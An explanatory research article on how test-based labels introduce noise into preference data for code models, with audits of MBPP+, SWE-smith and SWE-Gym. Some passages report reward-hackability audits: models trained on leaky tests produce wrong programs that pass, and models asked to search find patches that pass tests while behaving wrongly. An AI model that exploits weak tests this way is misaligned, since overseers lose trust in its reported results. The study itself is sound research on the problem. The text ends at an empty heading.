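# Test errors as label noise in preference data for code models

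## How test results become preference labels

A code model is a language model that writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text and source code, then train it further to write programs that work. This later training often uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same problem, with a label marking the better answer in each pair. People supply the labels for essays and conversation, but a computer can label code by running both programs against a set of tests and marking the one that passes as better.

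Labeling programs by their test results takes little effort because nobody has to read the code, but the labels are only as reliable as the tests. A test may miss a bug, reject a correct program that works in a way the test's author did not foresee, or fail by chance on a busy machine. The model then learns from some wrong labels, a problem statisticians call label noise.

### From a problem to a pair

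MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a collection of 974 short Python exercises, includes a problem that asks for a function to delete the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. *CATMark* (2025), a paper on watermarking language model output, reprints the problem's three tests. The function must return `"heo"` for `"hello"` and `"l"`, `"bcd"` for `"abcda"` and `"a"`, and `"H"` for `"PHP"` and `"P"`. These tests make up the problem's test suite, and a program's verdict is whether it passes or fails the suite.

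The pipeline starts by asking a language model for several programs that solve the same problem. The model draws each piece of a program at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same request produces different programs, some right and some wrong. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws eight programs per problem, while an earlier recipe described below draws a hundred.

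Each program then runs in a sandbox, an environment that isolates it from the rest of the machine. The original reason was security. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) notes that generated programs are often incorrect and that public code includes malicious programs, and its sandbox kept generated programs from altering the host computer or reaching the network. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes a stricter sandbox that kills any program making a request to the operating system that is not on a permitted list.

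A sandbox also needs time and memory limits, because a generated program may loop forever or fill the machine's memory and block every program after it. *Mercury* (2024), a benchmark of how fast generated code runs, allows each solution 30 seconds and 2,048 megabytes. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) allows 10 seconds and 2 gigabytes, which it describes as enough for even naive solutions to small problems. A program that needs 20 seconds would finish under the first time limit but time out under the second, so the test result depends partly on a setting that the problem statement doesn't mention.

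Usually, a program passes only if it passes every test. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* instead scores a program by the proportion of tests it passes, with a deduction for crashes and timeouts. The last step pairs a passing program with a failing program for the same problem, labeling the passing one "chosen" and the failing one "rejected". A problem yields no preference pair if all its samples pass or all fail. If it has many of each, someone has to choose which to pair. Nechnech and colleagues keep at most one passing and one failing program per problem.

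### What training does with a pair

The most widely used way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for human preferences. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to make a quantity called the loss smaller. The DPO loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\bigr), \qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}
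$$

with these symbols:

- $x$ is the problem, $y_w$ the chosen program and $y_l$ the rejected one (w for winning, l for losing).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of pairs in it, so the loss is an average over all pairs.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, writes program $y$ when given problem $x$.
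- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the training holds the model near the reference.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The quantity $s(y)$ is positive if program $y$ has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less probable. The loss depends only on the difference between the two programs' values, and it shrinks as the chosen program's value rises relative to the rejected program's.

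The formula comes from an older model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score $r$ and a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. Rafailov and colleagues considered the language model that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model. They showed that, for this language model, an answer's score equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the problem. Both answers in a pair belong to the same problem, so this term cancels in $r_1-r_2$, leaving the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded preferences, and it can be minimized without first building a separate scoring model.

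Each training step moves the parameters in a direction that makes the chosen program more probable and the rejected program less probable. The step is weighted by how badly the model currently orders the two. At the start, the model equals its reference, $s$ is zero for both programs, and every pair has a weight of one half. If the difference inside $\sigma$ later reaches 4 in favour of the chosen program, the weight drops to about 0.02 and the pair has little effect on training. If it reaches 4 in favour of the rejected program, the weight rises to about 0.98. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

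Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can fall while the chosen program becomes less probable, as long as the rejected program's probability falls faster. The formula has no term for correctness, so the test results affect the loss only by determining which program is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains on individual programs instead of pairs. Each program has a label of desirable or undesirable, and the loss raises or lowers its probability relative to a baseline that reflects how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. KTO can therefore use every sampled program, even when failures far outnumber passes.

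### Two early recipes

Two papers from 2024 applied this to code, with tests from quite different sources. *Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) used the tests that MBPP already had. Such suites are small, averaging 3.1 tests per problem according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). *Code-Optimise* took 384 problems from the training portion of MBPP and had four existing models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, write 100 programs for each. It kept only problems with at least two passing programs and one failing program, which left 183 problems for the smallest model and 261 for the largest. Training went through the data 30 times, drawing a new random pair for every problem at the start of each pass.

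They also wanted fast programs, so they timed each program over 50 runs. If the standard deviation exceeded a tenth of the average, they measured again, up to 1,000 times, and if the timing never settled, they recorded the program as failed. They describe this case as unlikely, but a program could pass every test and still be labeled "failed" because its running time varied too much. Yu (2026), in *SkelDPO*, adopts the 50 runs but excludes unstable programs from the data, which loses samples but avoids false failure labels.

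Besides the passed-versus-failed pairs, Gee and colleagues built pairs in which both programs passed but one was faster. These pairs are labeled by speed, not correctness. For the largest model, training on passed-versus-failed pairs raised the share of single attempts that passed from 23.7 to 34.1 percent on MBPP's held-out problems, and from 27.8 to 33.2 percent on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems. These scores also come from tests, so the gain in correctness is inferred from the higher pass rates rather than measured directly.

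In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write tests for instructions that had none. For each instruction, GPT-4 produced a reference solution, which is a program treated as correct, and tests for it. The pipeline ran the solution against the tests and discarded both if the solution failed. Across the three collections of instructions, between 42 and 64 percent of GPT-4's attempts passed this check, and an instruction ended up with three to five tests on average.

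The check catches contradictions between the solution and the tests, but GPT-4 wrote both. If it misread the instruction the same way both times, the wrong solution passes the wrong tests and the suite goes into use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this self-consistency only approximates a reliable judge of test outputs.

The model in training then wrote 20 programs per instruction, or 50 for the most complex collection. Zhang and colleagues first removed programs that had syntax errors or would not run. They labeled each remaining program as chosen if it passed all tests and rejected if it failed any, and discarded instructions with no passing program. They paired passing and failing programs at random for DPO and used all of them for KTO. CodeQwen-1.5-Chat, the strongest model they trained, improved from an average of 76.8 percent on HumanEval, MBPP and versions of both with more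 tests to 79.6 percent with DPO and 79.3 percent with KTO. DPO did worse than KTO on some other models, and Zhang and colleagues point to earlier reports that DPO can be unstable because it lowers the score of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one.

The pipeline has changed little since then. Nechnech and colleagues take their outcome labels from the test suites of TACO and APPS, two large collections of programming problems. Their main addition is a second set of labels for the individual functions inside a program.

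### Wrong verdicts and wrong pairs

The MBPP problem of removing the first and last occurrences of a character from a string is small enough to show each kind of error. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) uses it as an example and gives the obvious plan of finding the positions of the first and last occurrences, then removing both characters. Program A follows this plan. The string `"banana"`, which is not in the test suite, shows how A and three other programs differ in behaviour.

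| Program | What it does | Result for `"banana"`, `"a"` | In fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deletes the first and the last occurrence | `"bnan"` | correct | pass |
| B | deletes the first two occurrences | `"bnna"` | wrong | pass |
| C | does the same as A, but names its function `remove_occ` where the tests call `remove_Occ` | `"bnan"` | correct | fail |
| D | deletes only the first occurrence | `"bnana"` | wrong | fail |

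Program B is a false positive, a wrong program that passes. In all three tests the character occurs exactly twice, so the second occurrence is also the last, and both A and B pass. Bugs like this occur in real model output. Gee and colleagues print six programs for this problem, one from the original model and five from versions they trained in different ways. None of the six looks for the last occurrence. Three delete the first two occurrences and three delete every occurrence, but all six pass all three tests.

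Program C is a false negative, a correct program that fails the tests. The problem description does not name the function, so a model that sees only the description has to guess the name the tests use, and a wrong capital letter makes every test stop with an error. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, put the required names into their prompts to prevent this. The sandbox that runs the tests can also cause false negatives. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that another group's sandbox occasionally failed correct solutions.

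Passing programs can only be chosen and failing programs can only be rejected, so these four programs allow four pairs:

| Chosen | Rejected | What the pair is |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | a sound pair: correct over wrong |
| B | C | a reversed pair: wrong over correct |
| A | C | a tied pair: both correct |
| B | D | a tied pair: both wrong |

In a reversed pair, the chosen program is wrong and the rejected one is correct. Training on B over C makes the faulty method more probable and the right one less so. A reversed pair requires two wrong verdicts, while a tied pair requires only one. The programs in a tied pair are both correct or both wrong, so the label implies a difference in correctness that does not exist. The label may still reflect some other difference. In A over C, for instance, the chosen program uses the function name that the tests expect, which is useful to learn but unrelated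 to the method.

None of this shows up in the data, which records both A over D and B over C as a pass paired with a fail. Nechnech and colleagues found partial evidence of the problem when they tested the functions inside each program separately. Depending on the model they were training, they counted between 1,194 and 1,428 conflicts in which the whole program passed its suite but a function inside it failed its own tests. Some of these may be real bugs that the suite missed. Others may be faults in the function tests, which a model wrote, or failures on inputs that the full program never gives that function.

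Liu and colleagues state the assumption that the other recipes leave implicit. Their formal objective assumes that every instruction has a ground-truth test that perfectly checks the correctness of any program. Just before this, they note that the tests people actually have "can also be incomplete or even wrong". A pipeline that converts test verdicts directly into labels uses those tests in place of the perfect one, so it treats a program as correct exactly when it passes them.

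## Wrong programs that pass and correct programs that fail

A test suite with no test for a bug will pass the buggy program on every run, and one with a faulty test will fail the same correct program every time. Rerunning the tests can expose chance failures but not these errors. Finding them requires more tests or a close look at the programs.

### Bugs the tests never reach

The following function should write a whole number in another base, for any base from 2 to 10:

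```python
def to_base(x, base):
    digits = ""
    while x > 0:
        digits = str(x % base) + digits
        x = x // base
    return digits
```

The loop divides `x` by the base, puts the remainder in front of the digits found so far, and repeats with the quotient. `to_base(8, 3)` returns `"22"`, which is right, because 8 is two threes plus two. But `to_base(0, 3)` returns an empty string instead of `"0"`, because the loop never starts. The function could pass a thousand tests if none of them uses zero as the input.

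Programmers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. The single test `to_base(8, 3) == "22"` runs every line of the function. It also achieves full branch coverage, a stricter measure of whether each condition has come out both true and false, since `x > 0` is true twice and then false. The function is still wrong because it lacks a line to handle zero. Coverage measures only existing code, so it can't detect the missing line.

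Models write bugs like this one. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) collected 557 incorrect solutions by six models to the problems in HumanEval, which average 7.7 tests each. Manual checks found 19 solutions that passed every test but were wrong, including one by GPT-3.5 that fails when its input `x` is 0.

A line can also run without any test checking what it computes. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) used Pynguin to generate tests automatically, and these covered an average of 93.2 percent of branches on one collection of Python classes. In a manual check of 78 cases, 88.5 percent of the generated suites contained explicit assertions, which compare a result with an expected value. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't establish that the expected values are correct.

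Tests with high coverage can still miss many bugs. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), models wrote tests after seeing a task description and an incorrect program. On average across three collections of problems, their tests ran 86.5 percent of the lines but caught only 38.1 percent of a constructed set of bugs. Coverage is also no longer very useful for comparing test suites that models write. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared 40 combinations of model and prompt, and median line coverage was 100 percent for all of them.

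### What MBPP's tests let through

Running the programs that passed a test suite against many more tests measures more directly what the suite misses. MBPP+, an extension of MBPP, provides an average of 105.4 automatically generated tests per task, compared with 3.1 in the original.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used the two sets to audit the original tests. A small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, wrote 16 programs for each task, and each program ran against both sets separately. The paper counts a program as a false positive if it passes the original tests and fails the added ones, and defines a task's leakiness as the fraction of its passing programs that are false positives. Of all programs that passed MBPP's own tests, 15.3 percent were false positives.

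The errors were spread very unevenly across tasks. The same model then trained on 250 of the tasks, earning a reward for each program that passed the original tests, which produced many more programs to count. On the 77 tasks where at least one of the 16 earlier samples had been a false positive, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173. Sixteen samples per task were therefore enough to identify, before training, the tasks that would produce most of the false positives.

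The paper reports several percentages that are easy to confuse, because each is a share of something different:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3% | programs that fail the added tests | programs by the untrained model that pass the original tests |
| 45.9% | programs that fail the added tests | programs rewarded in training, on the 77 leaky tasks |
| 2.1% | programs that fail the added tests | programs rewarded in training, on the other 173 tasks |
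| 8.82% | rewarded programs that fail the added tests | all programs written in training, rewarded or not |
| 47.57% | programs confirmed as wrong on review | the 2,821 rewarded programs that fail the added tests |

The paper's discussion section treats the 8.82 percent as a share of all programs, which fits the other numbers. One passage instead describes it as a share of rewarded programs, but that can't be right, because false positives made up about 15 percent of rewarded programs throughout training.

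Sixteen samples can miss a leak in a task's tests, especially on a hard task where few samples pass. The programs written during training exposed false positives on 74 tasks that had looked clean. But these tasks added little to the total, and about half of all false positives came from 18 tasks. Much the same tasks leaked for different models. When two unrelated small models went through the same audit, the leakiness of individual tasks had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.75 between models.

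Failing an added test does not prove that a program is wrong. The paper therefore classified all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main model's five training runs, using written rules that a human reviewer approved task by task. It confirmed that 1,342 of them (47.57 percent) were wrong code. In most of the remaining cases, the added tests or the task description were at fault.

Some of the added tests have wrong expected outputs. These outputs come from running a reference solution, and the reference solution for one task has a bug. The task is to find the length of the longest run of uppercase letters in a string, but the reference overwrites its running maximum instead of keeping the larger value. For `"Aaa"`, it returns 0 instead of 1. Because of this bug, 48 of the task's 102 added tests reject a correct program.

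In other cases the reference solution follows a rule that the description doesn't mention. One task is to remove names that begin with a lowercase letter. The reference also removes any name with a capital after the first letter, such as "McKay", so a program that follows the description fails 38 of 111 tests. Another description doesn't specify whether an empty expression counts as having balanced brackets, and 60 of that task's 81 recorded programs failed only on the empty string.

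Some tests also used inputs that the task rules out. A function for whole numbers received `1000000.0`, which Python treats as a float, and correct programs crashed on it. The review excused all 97 programs recorded for that task. Some correct programs were also slow and timed out on the large inputs in the added tests.

The 47.57 percent share of wrong code depends heavily on judgment. It was 68.84 percent under the first set of rules and fell as the reviewer accepted more reasons not to count a program as wrong. The revisions only added such reasons, so they could not raise the figure. The excused programs are also concentrated in a few tasks, and weighting every task equally gives an average share of wrong code of 80.8 percent. Because programs cluster by task, the paper gives a wide 95 percent interval of 36.4 to 60.5 percent around its main figure. Repeating the exercise with the two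 other models gave 45.37 and 62.78 percent, the latter after less thorough checking.

If about 15 percent of the programs that MBPP's tests rewarded failed the added tests, and a little under half of those were really wrong, then about 7 percent of the rewarded programs were confirmed as wrong. This rough error rate for the labels is about half the share that failed the added tests, and it excludes wrong programs that passed those tests too.

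### Wrong patches in released training data

MBPP's exercises take a few lines of code to solve. Coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands, train on much larger tasks from real software projects. In each task, the agent receives a project's code and an issue, which is a written report of a bug or missing feature. The agent then writes a patch, a set of edits to the code, which passes or fails the project's tests. The reference solution, often called the gold patch, is the patch known to fix the issue.

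*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches that had passed such tests and gone into training data. The largest set came from SWE-smith, which makes tasks by inserting bugs into working projects, so the reference fix just undoes the bug. Its creators trained a model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on 5,016 records of an agent solving tasks, and released the records. They had kept each record because its patch passed the tests.

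Rajan recovered the patch from 3,973 of these records and set aside the 280 patches that matched the reference fix. The audit then took one of the remaining patches per task from 12 projects and obtained a result for 873 of them. For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which ones the issue described. The script ran twice on the reference fix, to exclude inputs whose results varied, and once on the accepted patch.

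Of the patches, 60.7 percent behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input. This figure includes patches that differed only on inputs the issue does not describe, where different behaviour may be acceptable. The share that differed on an input the issue does describe was 19.4 percent (169 patches).

Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each of those 169 patches against the issue and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences involved details such as ordering, formatting or random draws, and in 15 cases the accepted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. In one of the wrong fixes, a registry loaded 400 components instead of 589.

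The 60 wrong fixes are 6.9 percent of the 873 patches. A second review by another Claude model agreed on 56 of them and marked 32 more as wrong, so the rate is 6.4 percent if both reviews must mark a patch as wrong and 10.5 percent if one is enough. No person labelled any of these cases. The 873 patches exclude those identical to the reference fix, so the share of wrong fixes among all accepted patches would be slightly lower.

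Rajan ran the same check on R2E-Gym, where the reference fixes are real changes from the projects' histories. Of 485 patches, 16.7 percent differed from the reference on an input the issue described, and 5.4 percent were judged wrong in the review. One wrong patch set a browser cookie for every subdomain of a site, which the option in question exists to prevent.

The rate was lower again in Open-SWE-Traces, a collection released by NVIDIA. The review confirmed 9 wrong fixes among 384 passing patches, or 2.3 percent, though it left some suspicious cases unexamined. Seven of the nine were partial fixes or broke something else. The other two passed because the original developers had included unrelated work in the same change and the tests checked only that work, so a patch could ignore the issue completely and still pass.

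The rates are much higher when a model is asked to look for wrong patches that pass. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4 to do this on 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and for 22.4 percent of them it found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8 percent. The 2 to 7 percent found in the training sets is more relevant to label noise in existing data, because those patches came from agents working on the task rather than searching for weaknesses in the tests.

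### Correct programs that fail

False negatives usually occur when a test checks something the task description doesn't specify. In one MBPP task, for example, the tests call a function named `remove_Occ`, but the description doesn't give that name. Tests for repository tasks are especially prone to this because they come from the same change as the reference fix, and they check details of that fix that another developer could reasonably have done differently.

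*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from SWE-Gym, a training collection built from GitHub issues. One issue asks the developers of pandas, a Python library for data analysis, to discourage a certain way of loading data. It doesn't specify the wording of the warning users should see, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact text. In one batch of eight attempts, every program added a warning. Two used the developers' wording and passed, and four failed only because their wording was different.

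Some tests require behaviour that isn't in the issue. One issue for moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, is a request to return long lists of accounts in pages, but one of the tests also requires paging for a second kind of list. During training, 30 of 40 attempts failed only that test. In another SWE-Gym task, the test uses a private method and a private flag that aren't named in the issue, so a correct fix with a different internal structure fails.

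Many tasks also have more than one valid output, as the 91 harmless differences in Rajan's SWE-smith audit illustrate. A test that compares output with the reference character by character will fail a program that returns the right items in another acceptable order or format.

Many tests written by models are also broken. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to catch known wrong patches, then ran the tests on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear pass or fail, the reference fix failed 65 (61.9 percent). A closer look at six tests of this kind found mistakes such as a wrong import path and an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour. A pipeline that used such tests without checking them would fail many correct programs.

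Running each test on the reference solution first removes these, but it can't detect a test that fits the reference too closely, because the reference has the exact wording or private method that the test looks for. The faulty MBPP+ tests agree with their reference solutions for the same reason. The standard check for repository tasks has the same limitation. It admits a task if the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them, which shows that a program can pass but not that every correct program will.

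### How often SWE-Gym's tests reject correct fixes

To find out how common such tests are, Zhang and colleagues audited every assertion in the SWE-Gym tests that the original code fails and a fix should pass. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each assertion along with the issue and the relevant code. If either model flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct fix, the researchers tested it in an experiment.

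In the experiment, a coding agent based on each model wrote a "witness", the paper's term for a patch that does what the issue asks but departs from the reference fix in the suspect detail. If the test requires a certain error message, for instance, the witness raises the same error with a different message. The agent then ran the tests. A task counted as having a false negative if the witness failed the suspect assertion and the model that wrote the witness considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each model also reviewed the other's witness and the two debated the case. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

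Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55 percent) had a test that rejected a correct fix. In about half of these, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. Tests for interfaces that the issue never specified, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and some tasks had more than one of these faults.

Running the witness proves that the test depends on the suspect detail. Whether the issue settles that detail is still a matter of opinion, and the models upheld different verdicts on 128 of the 1,091 tasks. One disputed issue reports that a function mishandles arrays with no dimensions, but demonstrates the cause with a plain integer. The test also tries an integer, so a fix that only repairs arrays fails, and it is debatable whether it should.

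Two of the paper's authors checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that the issue and the code left the matter open for 33 of 45 suspect assertions. Of 30 assertions chosen for comparison, one author said this of only 3 and the other of only 1. The models therefore detected a real problem, but the 55 percent may be somewhat high, since their errors mostly inflate it. When Zhang and colleagues applied the full procedure to 79 randomly chosen tasks that had seemed fine, they found a false negative in only two.

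The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers added the missing requirement to the issue for some of the faulty tasks and left the tests alone. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, tried each task eight times before and after the change. It succeeded an average of 2.1 more times out of eight on 154 repaired tasks, while its average on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a sentence that gave the expected error message raised its successes from zero to seven. A sentence like that would not have helped so much if the tasks had only been difficult.

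### Unsolved tasks and faulty tests

Faulty tests were much more common in the tasks that the model never solved. Zhang and colleagues drew a training sample of 512 original tasks, excluding any that the model solved on all eight attempts. Tests rejected correct fixes in 74 percent of the 77 tasks it never solved, compared with 20 percent of the 435 it solved at least once. This makes sense, since even a skilled model can't produce an exact sentence that a test requires but the task never gives.

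These two percentages use a stricter count than the overall 55 percent, because they leave out tasks that an added requirement could repair. Including those tasks raises them to 83 percent for unsolved tasks and 28 percent for solved ones. Counting only the verdicts that both models upheld lowers them to 68 and 13 percent. Hand labels from a separate project, which cover many of the same tasks, give 61 and 21 percent. The gap is large in every case.

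Developers commonly discard training tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard for now. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at first discarded tasks that their model failed in all 16 attempts, because such tasks contributed nothing to training, and brought tasks back once the model had learned to solve them. The SWE-Gym results suggest that many discarded tasks have bad tests and would stay unsolved however good the model became. A preference pipeline drops such tasks automatically because they yield no pairs, but it keeps the 20 percent of solvable tasks whose tests reject some correct programs.

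A program that fails a faulty test may still be wrong. To see how many failures the faulty tests explained, Zhang and colleagues disabled the suspect assertions and reran programs that had failed during training. They could do this cleanly for 20 of the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved. Of 515 failing programs on those tasks, 153 (30 percent) now passed. Some of the 153 may have bugs that the remaining tests miss, but the figure roughly indicates what share of "rejected" labels on such tasks are wrong.

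### Wrong patches that pass in SWE-Gym

Zhang and colleagues also looked for false positives, using only tasks that had passed the first part of the audit. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task eight times and produced 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests. Claude and GPT labelled each patch as correct, incorrect or uncertain, without seeing the tests or the reference fix.

A patch counted as a false positive only if both models called it incorrect and a script confirmed that it had broken something that worked before. The script, which the paper calls a counterexample, had to produce the same output on the original code and the reference fix, but a different output on the patch. For instance, one pandas patch passed every test but ignored a function's `into` option.

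By this standard, 484 of the 1,854 passing patches (26.1 percent) were wrong. Another 37.3 percent were undetermined, and 36.6 percent were correct according to both models. The true rate could be higher, because the method finds only patches that break existing behaviour and misses incomplete fixes. It could also be lower. Two of the authors examined 15 of the false positives, and one judged 10 of the patches incorrect while the other judged 12 incorrect.

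This is several times the 6.9 percent that Rajan found in SWE-smith, but the two audits covered different mistakes. Rajan counted patches that went wrong on a case described in the issue, while Zhang and colleagues counted patches that damaged something else, which Rajan's review mostly left aside. The patches also came from different models and were written for different tasks. Neither figure can be used as a general error rate for passing programs, and each probably leaves out many errors that the other audit would have caught.

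False positives occurred in 224 of the 432 tasks with at least one passing patch, whereas the errors in MBPP were confined to a minority of tasks. They made up between 19 and 36 percent of passing patches at every level of difficulty for the model. Dropping the unsolved tasks removes many false negatives from SWE-Gym, but no similar filter based on difficulty would remove its false positives.

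## Flaky tests, timeouts and sandbox failures

A correct program can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its code or to what the test checks, such as a slow network, a busy machine or an unlucky random number. Programmers call a test flaky if it can pass or fail on the same unchanged program. Running a flaky test again may give the right result, whereas the faulty assertions in SWE-Gym reject the same correct fix on every run.

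In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 400 times each, 200 times in a fixed order and 200 in a random order. They found that 7,571 tests (0.86 percent) passed in some runs and failed in others. These flaky tests came from only 4.5 percent of the projects, with an average of seven or eight per affected project.

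### How chance gets into a test

Most of these tests (59 percent) depended on the order in which the suite ran. Tests in the same project often share state, such as a global setting, a file or a database connection. One test may change a setting without restoring it, so a later test that relies on the original value fails. In other cases a test needs an earlier one to open the connection, and fails when it runs alone. The first pattern was about four times as common as the second.

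Test order rarely matters for a short exercise with three assertions that always run in the same sequence, but it matters for repository tasks, where a pipeline may run tests in parallel or run only some of them. Candidate programs can also share state. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests, evaluates several programs for a problem one after another in a single process. This reduces the load on the sandbox, but a program that alters a shared library could change the verdict on the next program.

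Another 28 percent of the flaky tests in the Python study failed because of the machines that ran them, for instance when a required package failed to install or the disk was full. Gruber and colleagues classified 100 of the remaining tests by hand and found that 42 depended on the network and 37 on random numbers. One network test requested a location's coordinates from an online map service and failed when the reply took more than ten seconds. One of the random tests shuffled a deck of 52 cards and checked that the top card had changed, but a fair shuffle leaves the same card on top about once in 52 attempts.

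Random inputs can also let a wrong program pass. Hypothesis, a Python library, generates new test inputs on each run to try to break the program, so it may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next.

Python's sets, which are unordered collections, are a less obvious source of randomness. Since version 3.3, Python has by default hashed strings with a new random seed in each process, so the order of strings in a set can change between runs. Suppose a problem asks for a list of words without duplicates, in their original order, and a program returns `list(set(words))`. With two different words, the order is right in about half of all runs. Fixing the seed would make the verdict repeatable, but with about half of the possible seeds this wrong program would pass every time.

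Tests can also depend on the clock. One test in the study scheduled a job to run every five minutes and checked that the next run was at least a second away, so it failed if it started in the last second before a run.

Concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time, causes failures that depend on which part finishes first. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Uber that starts a background task and checks that the task has made a certain call. The test doesn't wait for the task to finish, so it can fail when the machine is heavily loaded. The paper's tool runs a test 1,000 times to reproduce failures like this one.

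Concurrency caused the flakiness in only 3 of the 100 hand-classified Python tests, but the causes vary by language and type of software. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) reviews studies that found concurrency to be the main cause in JavaScript projects and Android apps. A pipeline that trains on several languages therefore needs precautions against more than one cause of flakiness.

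### Busy machines and memory limits

Many flaky tests fail more often when the machine has fewer computing resources. In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ran the test suites of 52 projects 300 times under each of 16 configurations, with various restrictions on processor, memory, disk and network. For 46.5 percent of the flaky tests, the failure rate differed significantly between restricted and unrestricted machines. Processor time had the largest effect, followed by memory.

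One of these tests checks a Java library that runs small scripts under strict limits. With four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, the test failed in 2 of 300 runs. It failed in 80 with a tenth of a core, and in 18 with four cores and half a gigabyte of memory. The script only defines a function that returns 42, and raising its time limit from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds hardly changed the failure rates. Silva and colleagues attribute the failures to the resources that the Java application and the library themselves need.

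Memory limits can kill a program that exceeds them only briefly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Each task runs in an isolated environment called a container, and the benchmark recommends an amount of memory for it. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount and killed it if it used more. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8 percent of tasks under this rule, 2.1 percent when containers could use three times the recommended resources, and 0.5 percent without a limit.

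The first of these reductions did not significantly change the agents' scores, because most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the recommended resources, scores rose faster than errors fell. The extra resources made the tasks easier by letting agents use methods that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large libraries.

These figures come from benchmark runs, not from labelling training data, but they suggest that crashes create false labels only on programs that would have passed. A crash can't make a wrong program pass, and a wrong program that would have failed is still labelled a failure. Crashes will therefore mislabel more good programs in a pipeline whose model solves most of its tasks than in one whose model mostly fails.

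### Two kinds of time limit

Programming contests set time limits to rule out slow methods. If a problem requires sorting a million numbers within two seconds, a program that compares every pair of numbers doesn't meet the requirement, so a timeout is the right verdict.

Other limits exist only to protect the pipeline. Wang and colleagues stop each run after ten seconds so that slow programs don't hold up training. If the problem sets no speed requirement, a correct program can exceed such a limit, as some MBPP programs did on the large added inputs.

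Many pipelines record both cases as a failure. A safer design also records the reason, and treats a timeout under a protective limit as a missing verdict. But programs with infinite loops would then never receive a label, and they are useful examples of wrong code. The pipeline could instead rerun timed-out programs on an idle machine with a much longer limit. A program that still hasn't finished after ten times the original limit is probably stuck in a loop or far too slow to be useful.

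Even when a time limit is part of the problem, whether a program passes can depend on chance if its running time is close to the limit. Gruber and colleagues report a test that failed because it took 201.15 milliseconds against a deadline of 200. A correct program that normally runs just under its limit will sometimes fail in the same way, and a program that is normally slightly too slow will sometimes pass. Excluding programs that run close to the limit avoids both errors.

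### Larger suites fail more often

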